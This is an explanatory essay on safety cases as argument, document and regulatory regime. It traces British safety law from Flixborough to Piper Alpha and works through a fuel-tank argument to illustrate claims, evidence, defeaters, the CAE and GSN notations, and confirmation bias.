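# Safety case as argument, document and regulatory regime

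## How one term came to have three meanings

A safety case is, roughly, a reasoned and documented justification for claiming that something dangerous, such as a nuclear reactor, an oil platform or a military aircraft, is safe enough to operate. The practice developed in Britain, where the law has at various times required operators of nuclear plants, chemical works, offshore platforms and railways to produce one. Australia and the European Union later adopted versions of it for offshore oil and gas. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases have since become more prominent in the safety policies of leading AI developers.

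People disagree about what "safety case" refers to. Some engineers use it to mean a piece of reasoning, while a nuclear inspector means a set of files. An oil executive may mean the whole legal arrangement under which a company has to satisfy a regulator before it starts work. The history explains how these meanings arose, but it is hard to follow without some vocabulary from British safety law, which the example of a fish-and-chip shop can introduce.

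### Hazards, duties and rules

The shop has a fryer full of hot oil over a gas flame. The oil is a *hazard*, meaning a condition or substance that can cause harm. The law requires the owner to control the risk, which makes the owner the *duty holder*. Inspectors may visit, but they do not run the fryer, and the owner remains responsible.

A legislator worried about fires in shops that fry food can write two kinds of rule. "Keep a fire blanket within two metres of every fryer" is a *prescriptive rule*, which specifies the measure to take. "Take appropriate measures to protect people from fire" is a *goal-setting rule*, which specifies the result and leaves the means to the owner. The shop example is invented, but the goal-setting rule follows the form of a 1995 regulation on offshore fire and explosion, which Cullen (1996) gives as a model in *The Development of Safety Legislation*. Lord Cullen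 is the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry into the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster, and his lecture explains the choice between the two kinds of rule unusually well.

Prescriptive rules have advantages. Everyone knows what to do, and an inspector can easily check whether they have done it. Hartley Colliery in Northumberland had a single shaft, and when a pumping engine's beam snapped in 1862 and blocked it, 204 miners suffocated. Two years later a new law required every seam to have at least two shafts or outlets, and leaving that choice to the mine owners would probably have added nothing. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson 2002), an Australian offshore regulator's history of the subject, gives a factory example. Under a British rule of 1965, nobody could use a power press after a tool change until an appointed person had tested every safety device on it. Many people credit that rule with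 a dramatic fall in accidents, but Wilkinson doubts that anyone researched this in detail, and thinks the rule would have done less without inspectors to enforce it.

Detailed rules go out of date, multiply, and miss cases that nobody foresaw. Cullen gives an example from the United States, which at one point had 140 regulations on wooden ladders, including one that specified the grain of the wood. (The figure comes from Philip Howard's *The Death of Common Sense*, a polemic against over-regulation.) Zotov (2021), in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, describes an example from Piper Alpha itself. The regulations required water spray over the whole production deck, although according to Zotov only a few areas needed it. Pumps could lift only so much seawater to that height, so covering the whole deck meant using fine nozzles, which kept blocking because seawater is corrosive. Inspectors had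 the blocked nozzles cleared, but others had blocked by the next inspection. Complying with the rule had pushed the designers towards a worse system. Zotov also believes a working system could have stopped the initial fire, but the example does not depend on that larger claim.

Goal-setting rules have the opposite weakness, because somebody has to decide how much is enough. The Factories Act 1961 required employers to fence securely every dangerous part of machinery, without saying which parts were dangerous. The courts spent years deciding, and narrowed "dangerous" to cover only reasonably foreseeable dangers.

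British law generally requires risks to be reduced until they are *as low as reasonably practicable*, or ALARP. The meaning of the phrase goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which Lord Justice Asquith said that the owner must compare the risk with the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The owner may decline to act only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk, and must make the comparison before any accident happens. In the chip shop, a cheap cut-out that stops the oil overheating is clearly required, but moving the fryer into a separate fireproof building to remove the small remaining risk is not. Between those extremes, a measure is still compulsory if it costs somewhat more than the risk reduction is worth. In a 1967 case, the House of Lords held that once an injured worker has shown that a workplace was unsafe, the employer must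 prove that it did everything reasonably practicable.

None of this yields a number. *Explaining "Safety Case"* (Hopkins, 2012) says that "gross disproportion" is as vague as the phrase it is supposed to explain. Courts tend to rely on current good practice in the industry, but following it is not a complete defence, because a safer method may have been reasonably practicable all along. The requirements of the duty therefore change as technology does.

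Hopkins thinks the vagueness is worth having, and illustrates this with the aftermath of the disaster at BP's refinery in Texas City. In late 2009 the American workplace regulator proposed $87 million in new fines, and one dispute concerned relief valves. The industry's standard for them was a "recommended practice". BP replied that a recommendation is not a rule, and agreed to meet the standard only for new valves. Hopkins argues that this defence would have failed under a general ALARP duty, since the only question would have been whether BP had done all that was reasonably practicable. That may be a little optimistic, because BP also pointed out that existing valves at most American refineries fell short of the standard, and Hopkins himself says a court would consider industry practice.

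Cullen recommended that offshore law consist mainly of goal-setting rules, with prescriptive rules kept for some detailed measures. A duty to prepare a safety case fits neither kind neatly, because it prescribes a process (find the hazards, assess the risks, choose the controls, explain the choice) but lets the duty holder decide which controls to use.

### From the reactor licence to Piper Alpha

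*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) traces the idea to three disasters, the earliest of which was the 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor. The nuclear industry was the first to adopt the practice. Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, nobody may run a nuclear plant without a licence, and one of the standard licence conditions requires the operator to produce and maintain an adequate safety case. Cullen attributes such heavy control to people judging the hazard too great for anything less. The drawback is that the licensing body must build up enormous expertise of its own.

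Elsewhere the law was moving the other way. In 1972 a committee under Lord Robens reported on workplace safety in general. It found 30 Acts and some 500 sets of regulations, and concluded that there was too much law, that it was too elaborate, and that it focused too much on physical conditions and too little on workers and systems of work. Robens wanted rules to set goals where practicable, and those who create the risks to bear the main responsibility. Parliament put much of this into the Health and Safety at Work Act in July 1974. The Act's general duties require employers to protect both their own staff and members of the public "so far as is reasonably practicable".

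On 1 June 1974, while the bill was still before Parliament, a badly designed modification failed at a chemical plant at Flixborough in Lincolnshire, and tonnes of hot cyclohexane escaped and exploded. Wilkinson gives 28 dead and 36 injured on the site, with another 53 recorded casualties outside it. A committee of experts then had to work out how the state should control plants capable of such damage. In 1979 the committee argued against copying the obvious model, the nuclear one, because its members thought strongly interventionist licensing tended to move responsibility from the operator to the licensing body and to discourage innovation. They preferred what they called "supervised self-regulation", in which the operator works out its own solution and the regulator challenges it.

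By then, the 1976 release of toxic chemicals at Seveso, Italy, had led to European legislation on the same subject, which Britain implemented through the Control of Industrial Major Accident Hazards Regulations 1984. The regulations required manufacturers who used certain dangerous substances to write down what the substances were, how the plant and its management worked, what major accidents could happen and what would prevent or limit them.

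The terminology was already loose. Cullen calls the document that the 1984 regulations required a "safety case". Wilkinson, describing the same regulations, calls it a "safety report", then uses "safety case" as a general term for both. The loose wording covered a difference in substance, because the regulator did not formally accept or approve anything under the 1984 rules. It could keep demanding improvements until the information satisfied it, but a plant's right to operate did not depend on a decision about the document. A nuclear operator and a chemical manufacturer could therefore both say they had a safety case and be in quite different legal positions.

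None of this had reached the offshore oil industry when Piper Alpha, a large production platform in the North Sea, burned on 6 July 1988, killing 167 people. Cullen's report, published on 12 November 1990, made 106 recommendations. According to Barrell (1992), the government accepted all of them at once.

The first recommendation, quoted in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018), contains all three of the later meanings. Regulation should require each operator to submit to the regulator "a Safety Case in respect of each of its installations", which should demonstrate, among other things, that the operator has identified the major hazards and provided appropriate controls. The submission is a document, the demonstration that the controls are appropriate is an argument, and the requirement to submit it, backed by regulation, is the beginning of a legal regime.

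A separate proposal, which Cullen's lecture attributes to his eighth recommendation, was that the regulator should have to accept a safety case before work could lawfully go ahead. The two proposals soon merged. In May 1991 a minister told Parliament that operators would have to produce a safety case for every installation and have it accepted (Hansard, 1991). The regulator's later handbook, the Health and Safety Executive's *A guide to the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005*, presents preparing, submitting and accepting as a single "central recommendation".

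Cullen's report, in a passage quoted by Wendes (1992) in *One Company's Experience of Formal Safety Assessment*, says that a company works through the hazards chiefly to assure itself that its operations are safe, and "only secondarily" to demonstrate this to the regulator. Wendes, who was then preparing safety cases for BP's platforms, admits that this ranking was hard to keep. The regulations were still in draft, and his colleagues were trying to do the analysis as they thought best while guessing what the regulator would want to see. So within two years of the report, people inside a company that supported the idea could feel the exercise changing from reasoning for their own benefit into a submission for the regulator.

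### Four definitions

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote that different definitions "seem to be rife". She kept "assurance case" as the general term for a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system has some required property, such as security or reliability, and reserved "safety case" for one narrow meaning. Her usage can be compared with Hopkins's account and two others. One is in *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), the inspectors' guide of Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation. The other, from Adelard, a London consultancy that helped to write several British standards, is in *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, a paper by Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra.

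| Source | What "safety case" means there | What the definition names |
|---|---|---|
| Leveson | An argument for why the system is safe | The reasoning |
| Office for Nuclear Regulation | The totality of the documentation that demonstrates high standards of nuclear safety | The documents |
| Hopkins | The central part of a regime with several legal and institutional features, including a competent, independent regulator | The legal arrangement |
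| Bishop and colleagues (Adelard) | A body of evidence, set down in documents, that supplies a "convincing and valid argument" for the system being safe enough in a particular use and setting | The documents and the reasoning together |

The choice of definition affects whether a plant counts as having a safety case. Under the nuclear definition, an inspector can find out by looking at the files. Under Leveson's, the inspector has to find the reasoning, and a thousand pages of test results would not count without an explanation of why they show the plant is safe. Under Adelard's, the inspector must also judge the reasoning, because the argument has to be "convincing and valid". Read strictly, that wording means a file with an invalid argument is not a safety case. This is awkward, because people often need to say that a particular safety case was wrong.

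The categories in the table also overlap more than they appear to. The nuclear regulator defines a safety case by its documents, but expects those documents to state explicitly the argument for why risks are ALARP. In explaining the term, Hopkins mostly describes a regime, but in passing he calls the safety case itself "an argument made to the regulator". He and Leveson therefore define the safety case itself similarly, but Hopkins treats the audience as essential and Leveson's short definition leaves it out.

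Railway engineers have another definition. A participant in a mailing-list thread on system safety, *The Next Accident Awaits*, quotes the European signalling standard EN 50129, which defines a safety case as a documented demonstration that a product complies with its specified safety requirements. This definition covers both a document and an argument, but the argument shows only that the product complies. If the requirements omit a hazard, a safety case in this sense could be complete and correct even though the product is unsafe. The same participant offers his own definition, a rigorous argument set down in specified documents together with its evidence. This reverses the order of Adelard's definition, which starts with the evidence that provides the argument.

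### Three names, and a question

Using three separate names removes most of the confusion. A *safety argument* is the reasoning that links evidence to the claim that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. A *safety case report* is the document, or set of documents, that records the safety argument and its evidence. A *safety case regime* is a body of law under which an operator must submit a safety case report and a regulator must accept it before the activity may proceed. *Acceptance* is the regulator's formal decision that the report meets the legal test. By this standard, Britain's offshore law after Piper Alpha is a safety case regime, but the 1984 chemical rules are not, because they required a report but not its acceptance.

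A case from Wilkinson's paper illustrates all three meanings. An operator had modified a 1970s installation to take an extra pipeline from another field. While preparing the safety case, its engineers realised that long stretches of pressure-relief pipework had no emergency shutdown valves, so any failure there would have had major consequences. The company spent about £6 million on putting this right. The argument failed first, because the engineers could not show that the platform was safe enough with the pipework as it stood. The document, the safety case report, then set out the revised argument. The regulatory regime was the reason they were doing the exercise that year, though a careful company could have done it unprompted.

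Wilkinson concludes that the main benefit of a safety case comes from preparing it, and that the document matters less. This is easier to read as a claim about the safety argument, that the people who work it out gain most from it, than as a fourth meaning of the term. He was a regulator defending a system he had helped to run, and a few cases where the process caught a problem do not show how often it finds nothing or misses something.

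People who attack or defend "safety cases" may mean the argument, the document or the regulatory regime, and what would count as support for their position depends on which they mean. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) observe in *Safety Cases* that advocates have justified the practice with theories of argument, such as the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's, and with plausible common-sense reasons. A theory of argument may give good grounds for making safety reasoning explicit, but not for letting a regulator forbid work until it has accepted a document.

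Critics can be just as easy to misread. Thompson and Taylor say they do not want to remove the regime, although their title asks whether safety cases are past their sell-by date. They object to safety case reports that run to 800 pages or more and serve hardly anyone but the regulator. Haddon-Cave (2017), the English judge who had reviewed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, told a nuclear industry audience that too many safety cases were decorative "shelf-ware", and that a safety case should be an aid to thinking. He criticised that kind of report because he wanted safety cases to work as arguments again.

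## The argument: how reasoning about safety is made explicit

When Haddon-Cave asked for safety cases that help people think, he was asking for better safety arguments, and nobody can check an argument that isn't written down. Tim Kelly, an engineer at the University of York, complained in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (2003) that many safety case reports leave out the reasoning. He had reviewed reports with hundreds of pages of failure analysis and very little on how the analysis bore on safety, so readers had to guess at the connection. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015), by John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International in California, quotes Kelly and two colleagues describing in 1995 how they had to annotate industrial reports to "pull out" the argument. They often found a convincing one, but only after doing work that the report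 writers should have done.

To make the reasoning explicit, an engineer states a claim, divides it into smaller claims, explains why those are enough to support it, attaches evidence to them, records the assumptions, and then looks for flaws in the argument. In practice people go back and forth between these steps.

### A fuel tank, step by step

A hypothetical fuel depot has one large petrol tank, which is filled by a pipeline. On average, a delivery runs too long once every two years, or 0.5 times a year, and the tank would then overflow without one of two safeguards. The first is an alarm in the control room, which alerts the operator to stop the pumps. This safeguard fails 1 time in 10. If it does, an automatic trip should close the inlet valve, and the trip fails 1 time in 100. The company's limit is one overflow in 1,000 years, or 0.001 a year.

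The top claim has to include the system's use and setting. Kelly illustrates this with a house-brick, which nobody can argue is safe without knowing what people will do with it. For the depot, "the tank is safe" might become a claim that the tank, when it receives petrol by pipeline at the present pumping rate with an operator on duty, overflows less than once in 1,000 years on average. Adelard's engineers call this replacement of a vague word with a number "concretion". The more specific claim also narrows what the argument can show. A tank that meets it could still leak from the bottom, and under British law a cheap improvement might still be reasonably practicable.

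Next the engineer divides the claim. People divide claims by component, by hazard, by mode of operation or by stage of life, and Rushby warns that no division works automatically. An aeroplane isn't safe merely because its wheels, rudder and wings are each safe. On the other hand, a system whose three parts take at most 3, 4 and 2 milliseconds will respond within 10, as long as passing the work between them takes no more than the millisecond left over. The tank overflows only if a delivery overruns and both protections fail, which suggests three sub-claims:

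- Deliveries overrun at most 0.5 times a year.
- The alarm and operator fail to stop an overrun at most 1 time in 10.
- The trip fails to stop an overrun at most 1 time in 100.

The next step is to show why these are enough. A rough calculation gives 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0005 overflows a year, which is half the limit.

The chance that both protections fail is the chance that the alarm and operator fail, times the chance that the trip fails *given that they already have*. The trip's figure of 1 in 100 is its chance of failing in general. Multiplying by that figure is justified only if the trip is no more likely to fail when the alarm or operator has failed. Writing the step out in full therefore adds a fourth sub-claim, that the two protections fail independently. Whoever did the multiplication had already assumed this, perhaps without noticing.

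Like the others, this claim needs evidence. Delivery logs might support the figure for overruns, and drills and test records the figures for the two protections. For independence, somebody has to look at the drawings. Suppose the drawings show that the alarm and the trip both take their reading from one level gauge, which sticks 1 time in 50. Suppose also that the drills started with the alarm already sounding, and that technicians tested the trip by feeding it a simulated signal, so neither figure includes the gauge. When the gauge sticks, neither protection acts. When it works, both still fail together 1 time in 1,000. The risk is therefore

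0.5 × (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0105 overflows a year,

about ten times the limit and about twenty times the first estimate. Nearly all of it comes from the gauge, so a trip ten times as reliable would hardly help.

The obvious repair is to give the trip its own gauge. If that gauge also sticks 1 time in 50, the alarm side fails about 11.8 per cent of the time and the trip side about 3 per cent, which puts the risk at roughly 0.0018 a year. That is still over the limit, because the original figures left out the gauges. Using a simple float switch that fails 1 time in 200 instead would bring the risk down to about 0.0009. That figure assumes that the gauge and the switch fail independently, which might not be true if, say, the same technician makes the same mistake calibrating both. Rushby (2017) makes the general point in *Assurance and Assurance Cases* that engineers cannot simply multiply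 the failure probabilities of two reliable channels, because their failures may not be independent.

A careful engineer might have spotted the shared gauge without a written argument, but writing one means that the question has to come up and gives colleagues a sentence they can object to.

The evidence itself can be better or worse. Robin Bloomfield of Adelard has worked on this with Rushby, and Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, ask for evidence that discriminates between a claim and its negation. Suppose the trip has passed twelve monthly tests in a row. A trip that fails 1 time in 100 would manage this with probability 0.89, but one that fails 1 time in 20 would manage it with probability 0.54. So a clean year doesn't tell the depot much about which kind of trip it has. One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby describe, where *e* is the evidence and *c* the claim, is

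(P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*)) / (P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not *c*)).

The confirmation measure is near zero for weak evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. If the rival claim is that the trip fails 1 time in 20, twelve clean tests score about 0.24 and fifty score about 0.77. Bloomfield and Rushby don't recommend calculating the measure in most cases. They think that asking informally whether the evidence favors the claim over its rival provides much of the benefit.

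Some statements, called assumptions, go into the argument without evidence. The depot might assume that nobody will raise the pumping rate, that the operator on duty has had training, and that nobody will sabotage the tank. Kelly wants a safety case report to name such assumptions in its opening section on scope. Rushby argues that an assumption differs little logically from any other sub-claim, because the conclusion is in doubt if either is false. Calling a statement an assumption mostly shows readers that other claims depend on it as background.

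### Trying to break it

A *defeater* is a reason that, if true, would break a step in an argument. Rushby compares defeaters in an argument to hazards in a system: people should look for both systematically. Without a method, people tend to look for evidence for what they already believe.

One method he suggests is to imagine that the top claim is false and then check whether at least one sub-claim rules that out. For example, petrol might run down the outside of the depot's tank because it flowed in from a neighbouring tank through a connecting valve that someone left open. No delivery overran, and if one had, the alarm and operator would have stopped it, as would the trip. All four sub-claims are true, but the tank has still overflowed. The argument needs another claim, that overrunning deliveries are the only way to overfill the tank.

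If an argument goes through a list of hazards one by one, Rushby adds a sub-claim that these are the only hazards. He agrees that nobody can ever be sure of this, as many engineers would point out, but wants the sub-claim included anyway. Reviewers can then concentrate on the evidence for it: how the team searched for hazards, how diligently, and how well the method has worked before.

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished a *rebutting* defeater, which contradicts the claim itself, from an *undercutting* one, which casts doubt on whether the claim follows from the support offered for it. Later writers added *undermining* defeaters, which attack the supporting evidence or sub-claims. A log entry showing two overflows in the past five years would rebut, or nearly rebut, the depot's claim. The shared gauge undercuts the original three-claim argument. If the trip's test records described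 a valve that the depot has since replaced, that would undermine the evidence. Rushby doesn't find this classification very useful for reviewing an argument, and a reviewer who found the old test records would not need to know which kind of defeater they were.

An engineer may respond to a challenge by changing the system, as with the float switch, or by changing the argument. Sometimes the challenge itself is wrong. For example, if a reviewer worries that a power cut would disable both protections, the engineer may be able to show that the pumps stop and the inlet valve closes whenever the power fails. Rushby would record such exchanges with the argument, including the challenges that failed, since later reviewers are likely to think of the same objections.

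Bloomfield and Rushby also propose a *countercase*, in which a separate team argues that the top claim is false. This team has the easier job, since one strong defeater is enough. However, if it works entirely on its own, its argument may be so different that its objections do not apply to the original. When Bloomfield and Rushby published the idea, they said its usefulness still had to be evaluated.

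### Two notations and their debt to Toulmin

Engineers can write a safety argument as ordinary prose, and Kelly thinks this can work if the prose is well structured. But he also reproduces a passage from a real report that is nearly impossible to follow, full of cross-references and hanging clauses, and observes that not every engineer who has to write a safety case report writes clearly. He thinks the larger problem is that several people can read the same prose and understand its argument differently.

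Two notations, *claims-argument-evidence* (CAE) and *Goal Structuring Notation* (GSN), try to make reasoning about safety explicit with boxes and arrows. Their history goes back to the late 1970s, when Britain was considering an American reactor design that relied more on computers, including for emergency shutdown. According to Rushby, the engineers preparing the safety case had no good way to fit computers into it, so they required an explicit argument linking the evidence to the goals. Adelard later developed CAE. GSN began in a University of York project in the early 1990s, and Kelly's doctoral thesis later did much to develop it. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) gives the current definition of GSN.

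Both notations owe something to Toulmin, who in the 1950s proposed a general model of how people argue. The parts correspond roughly as follows.

| Part of the argument | In the tank example | CAE | GSN | Toulmin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The conclusion | Less than one overflow in 1,000 years | Claim | Goal (rectangle) | Claim |
| Why the support is enough | An overflow needs an overrun and two independent failures | Argument | Strategy (parallelogram) | Warrant |
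| Support from the world | Trip test records | Evidence | Solution (circle) | Grounds |
| A condition the step depends on | The pumping rate stays the same | Side-warrant | Assumption (oval marked A) | Rebuttal, turned round |

GSN also has a symbol for context, such as the definition of the tank and its use, and another for justifications. Its rules require a goal to be a full sentence that could be true or false. A solution must be a noun phrase, because a file of test records is not itself a claim. No goal may support itself, directly or through others. GSN arrows run from a claim down to its support, while CAE arrows run the other way, and the two notations also use different shapes.

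The more important difference is in emphasis, with CAE users putting more effort into justifying each step and GSN users into the overall structure. The GSN standard makes the strategy box optional, so an engineer may connect a goal directly to its sub-goals. The depot's original argument could be drawn this way, as one rectangle above three others. The diagram would be correct GSN, but it would hide the assumption of independence just as the multiplication did. Rushby worries that each reader silently supplies a different reason for the missing step.

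A diagram can leave out the same claim that a sum does, as an example in the GSN standard shows. The example is about a control system with three hazards. The engineers have eliminated one, and the other two have probabilities below one in a million and one in a thousand a year. The example concludes, partly from this, that the system is acceptably safe. When Rushby rewrote the argument in his own textual form, he pointed out that this step assumes the hazards are independent and ignores combinations of them. The standard warns that using GSN doesn't make an argument true, and suggests that readers question other parts of the example.

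Kelly reports that companies using GSN found that everyone involved understood the arguments better and agreed on an approach sooner. He is well placed to know, but he is also one of the notation's main developers, and his evidence is users' experience, not a controlled comparison. Rushby accepts that diagrams may help people navigate a large argument, but doubts that they help much in judging whether the argument is good.

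Toulmin's model has six parts, and the tank argument fits them easily. The *grounds* are the records of overruns and failures. The *claim* is the rate of overflow. The *warrant* is that the failure rates of independent protections multiply, and the *backing* is whatever supports the warrant, here elementary probability theory. The *qualifier* gives the strength of the conclusion, such as "presumably". The *rebuttal* lists the exceptions, here the case where the two protections share a part.

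Toulmin wanted to challenge the idea that all good reasoning looks like formal logic. In one of his examples, as Rushby retells it, scarcely any Swedes are Roman Catholics and Petersen is a Swede, so almost certainly Petersen is not a Roman Catholic. This reasoning is sensible although the conclusion might be false. The early developers of safety arguments knew they could never prove a system safe, and Toulmin offered a respectable account of arguments that fall short of proof. Later writers seem to have added the idea of chaining the steps, so that the claim of one becomes the grounds of the next.

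CAE and GSN dropped Toulmin's qualifier, which Rushby regrets, because readers then can't tell whether a step is meant to prove its claim or only to make it likely. More generally, he thinks Toulmin's influence was unfortunate. Formal logic keeps the reasoning separate from the subject matter, and Toulmin gave that up because he had fields such as ethics in mind, where people dispute the starting points. Doubts about a fuel tank are mostly about the tank, not the reasoning, and can go into the premises without changing the logic. Rushby also cites an experiment in which Adelman and colleagues asked people to use Toulmin's model to judge the soundness of arguments in two made-up magazine articles. The results were inconclusive, though the task was far from engineering.

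### Valid arguments and true premises

An argument is *valid* if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and *sound* if it is valid and its premises are true. People easily confuse the two. Rushby borrows an example from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman: all roses are flowers, some flowers fade quickly, therefore some roses fade quickly. This is invalid, because the flowers that fade quickly might all be tulips, but many university students accept it as valid, presumably because the conclusion is true.

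The shared gauge can cause either kind of failure, depending on what the engineer wrote. With only the three original sub-claims, the argument is invalid, because all three can be true, on the tests the depot ran, while the tank overflows ten times as often as it should. Adding the claim of independence (and the claim that there is no other way to overfill the tank) makes the argument valid but unsound, because independence is false. The tank is equally dangerous in both cases, but a reviewer of the longer argument has a specific false statement to find, whereas a reviewer of the shorter one has to notice that something is missing. Software can check validity if someone has translated the argument into formal logic, but only people can judge whether the premises are true.

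A step in an argument is *deductive* if its premises guarantee the conclusion and *inductive* if they only make it likely. A whole safety argument is always inductive, since nobody knows everything about a system and its surroundings. Rushby nevertheless wants every step from sub-claims to a claim to be deductive, so that the only doubt is in the steps from evidence to the lowest claims. He argues that if sub-claims merely suggest a conclusion, either the step is a bad one or some missing statement would close the gap. The engineers should add that statement if they know what it is, and if they don't, they can't tell how big the gap is. For the depot, the missing statements were independence and the absence of other ways to overfill the tank.

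Rushby's proposal faces serious objections. The steps it requires are hard to construct, and Rushby himself called it radical and said it remained to be seen whether it was feasible. A deeper objection comes from the philosophy of science. A metal bar expands in proportion to its change in temperature, but only if nothing rigid encases it and nobody is hammering one end flat, and the list of such conditions has no obvious end. If the laws of physics have unwritten conditions, surely claims about tanks do too. Rushby concedes that certainty here would be "hubris", but thinks a firm claim gives reviewers more to attack than a step that admits to unspecified gaps. That depends on how reviewers behave, and a tired one might be just as likely to take the firm claim on trust.

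Another objection is that deduction needs stronger sub-claims, which may have weaker evidence behind them. He answers that engineers should change the design if no set of sub-claims is both strong enough and well enough supported. At the depot, that would mean fitting the float switch. By 2020 he and Bloomfield had settled on a softer rule, that reasoning should be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary".

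Rushby argues that the search for defeaters can stop when it has been so thorough that no new information would change the verdict. He takes this standard from the theory of knowledge and calls it *indefeasibility*. He explains it with a puzzle from Bertrand Russell. Alice looks at a clock that reads two and believes that it is two o'clock. It is, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief is true and she had a reason for it, but she was right by luck. Similarly, suppose a second depot has the same figures as the first, but has a separate, perfectly reliable gauge for each protection. An engineer there who multiplies the figures without checking the drawings gets 0.0005, which is correct, but only by luck.

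Nobody can meet the standard literally, because that would require surveying all the information that might turn up. Rushby asks, more realistically, that the engineers be unable to imagine any evidence that would change their minds. A team could meet that version by failing to think of such evidence, which is presumably why he also insists on outside reviewers with different points of view. *Assurance 2.0* has a version that is easier to apply. It lets doubts remain if the engineers know about them, have examined them and have made a conscious decision about them, and if no credible remaining doubt would overturn the conclusion. A depot could therefore accept a small chance that one technician miscalibrates both devices, but only after examining it.

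Nobody has a good way of measuring how close an argument comes to this. Rushby sees no way to put a number on the thoroughness of a search for defeaters, and recommends making it "as rigorously as feasible", which has some of the vagueness of "reasonably practicable". Confidence in the separate claims is a little easier to handle. If an engineer is 95 per cent sure of each of five claims, and the conclusion follows from them deductively, Bloomfield and Rushby would multiply the five figures, which gives about 77 per cent. This assumes that the doubts are independent, an assumption also hidden in the tank calculation. Adding up the doubts gives a more cautious 75 per cent, which holds even if they are related. Both figures measure how far the engineer trusts the argument, not how likely the tank is to overflow. Somebody could be 77 per cent sure of a claim that overflows happen less than once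 in 1,000 years.

### On a whiteboard

The depot manager, an operator and an instrument technician could work through most of the tank example in an afternoon at a whiteboard, using the delivery logs, test records and drawings. The technician may already know about the shared gauge from having replaced it, and the operator can explain which alarms people actually respond to. By the end they would have a full safety argument, with claims, reasons, evidence, assumptions and the objections they had considered. They could do this without writing a safety case report or having a regulator or anyone else accept the argument.

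According to Kelly, a company can have a document titled "Safety Case", with all the expected headings, and still have no safety case in the sense of an argument, because the document contains no convincing reasoning.

Someone will eventually wipe the whiteboard. Five years later a contractor might remove the float switch to save money and wire the trip back to the main gauge, with no way of knowing that anyone had relied on the two being separate.

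## How a safety argument misleads, and the proposed remedies

The manager, the operator and the technician at the whiteboard all want the depot to open. They can be honest and careful and still produce a bad safety argument, because people who want a conclusion tend to look for evidence in its favour. This problem would exist even without a report or a regulator, and so would two others. Engineers may work out the argument only when it is too late to change the design, and nobody has a reliable way to measure how much confidence a finished argument deserves.

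### Looking for support

This tendency is called confirmation bias. Leveson is the best-known critic to raise it as an objection to safety arguments, and the usual way of building such an argument seems to encourage it. The engineer writes down that the tank overflows less than once in 1,000 years, then asks at each step what would support the claim. For the trip, that is a year of monthly tests without a failure. Once those tests are in the diagram, that part looks finished, and nothing prompts anyone to ask whether trips of the same make have stuck at other depots.

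Bloomfield and Rushby give a subtler example. An analyst wants to show that a protection system is reliable, and has a report that it passed a certain number of random tests. An unreliable system could have produced the same report, because almost any system will eventually pass that many tests if nobody counts the failures in between. The analyst therefore has to check that the passes came in succession, with no other failures. The report was true, so a hopeful analyst would have had no reason to look further.

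Habli, Alexander and Hawkins argue that some of the critics' objections rest on false premises, but they consider confirmation bias a credible objection. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case without this bias. It is much less clear how often the bias leads a real team to the wrong conclusion.

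A conflict of interest can produce the same one-sided argument, but it is a different problem. A biased engineer would want to know about the shared gauge, so better habits of self-criticism can help. A manager whose bonus depends on the opening date might not want to know, and probably needs somebody else to check the work.

### Writing down the doubts

The most popular remedy, which Rushby recommends, is to search for defeaters and record them. In his and Bloomfield's diagrams, an unanswered defeater is red and turns blue once the engineers have dealt with it. Rushby and Bloomfield also restrict arguments to five standard kinds of step, each with its own conditions, to make the more common fallacies harder to commit.

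For the doubts that remain, *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) recommends estimating how likely the problem is and how bad it would be. Its example is a system that can tolerate two faults, which is probably enough for any expected mission, although a third fault could still occur.

People disagree about whether answering a defeater adds confidence in the argument. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) describes two views. One is that answering an objection only returns the argument to where it stood before anyone raised it. The other is that finding and answering it earns some extra confidence. Goodenough and colleagues, who take the second view, suggest reporting the number of answered defeaters out of the total, so a depot that had answered nine out of ten would score 9|10. But if the unanswered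 one concerns the shared gauge, the other nine hardly matter, and a team could improve its score by listing trivial objections. The first view seems right about the argument itself, though a reviewer does learn something about a team from seeing that it asked itself hard questions.

So far, the evidence for recording defeaters is mostly that people do it. Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners with experience of real assurance cases and found that peer review, defeaters and checklists were the most common ways of gaining confidence in them. Diemert had already published on his own experience of arguing with defeaters, and the team recruited through its professional contacts, so defeaters may be less common elsewhere. Bloomfield and Rushby reported in 2020 that they had trained several groups of engineers and managers in their ideas "with some success", but left a proper evaluation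 for later.

Published examples are also scarce. For *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), researchers searched two decades of papers and often found partial arguments that included no defeaters. They ended up with six arguments from ten papers, and had written some of those themselves, for small drones. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard form for each objection, with spaces for who raised it, their expertise, when the problem would arise and what risk remains. If projects published completed forms, researchers could at least compare the objections different teams had found.

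### Arguing after the design is fixed

While the depot is only a drawing, the team can give the trip its own float switch by adding a line. Once the tank is full of petrol, they may have to empty it first. That gives them a motive to argue that the gauge sticks less often than 1 time in 50, and they may well find some evidence for it. This is why Richard Hawkins, in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, treats leaving the safety argument until late as a cause of confirmation bias as well as a problem in itself.

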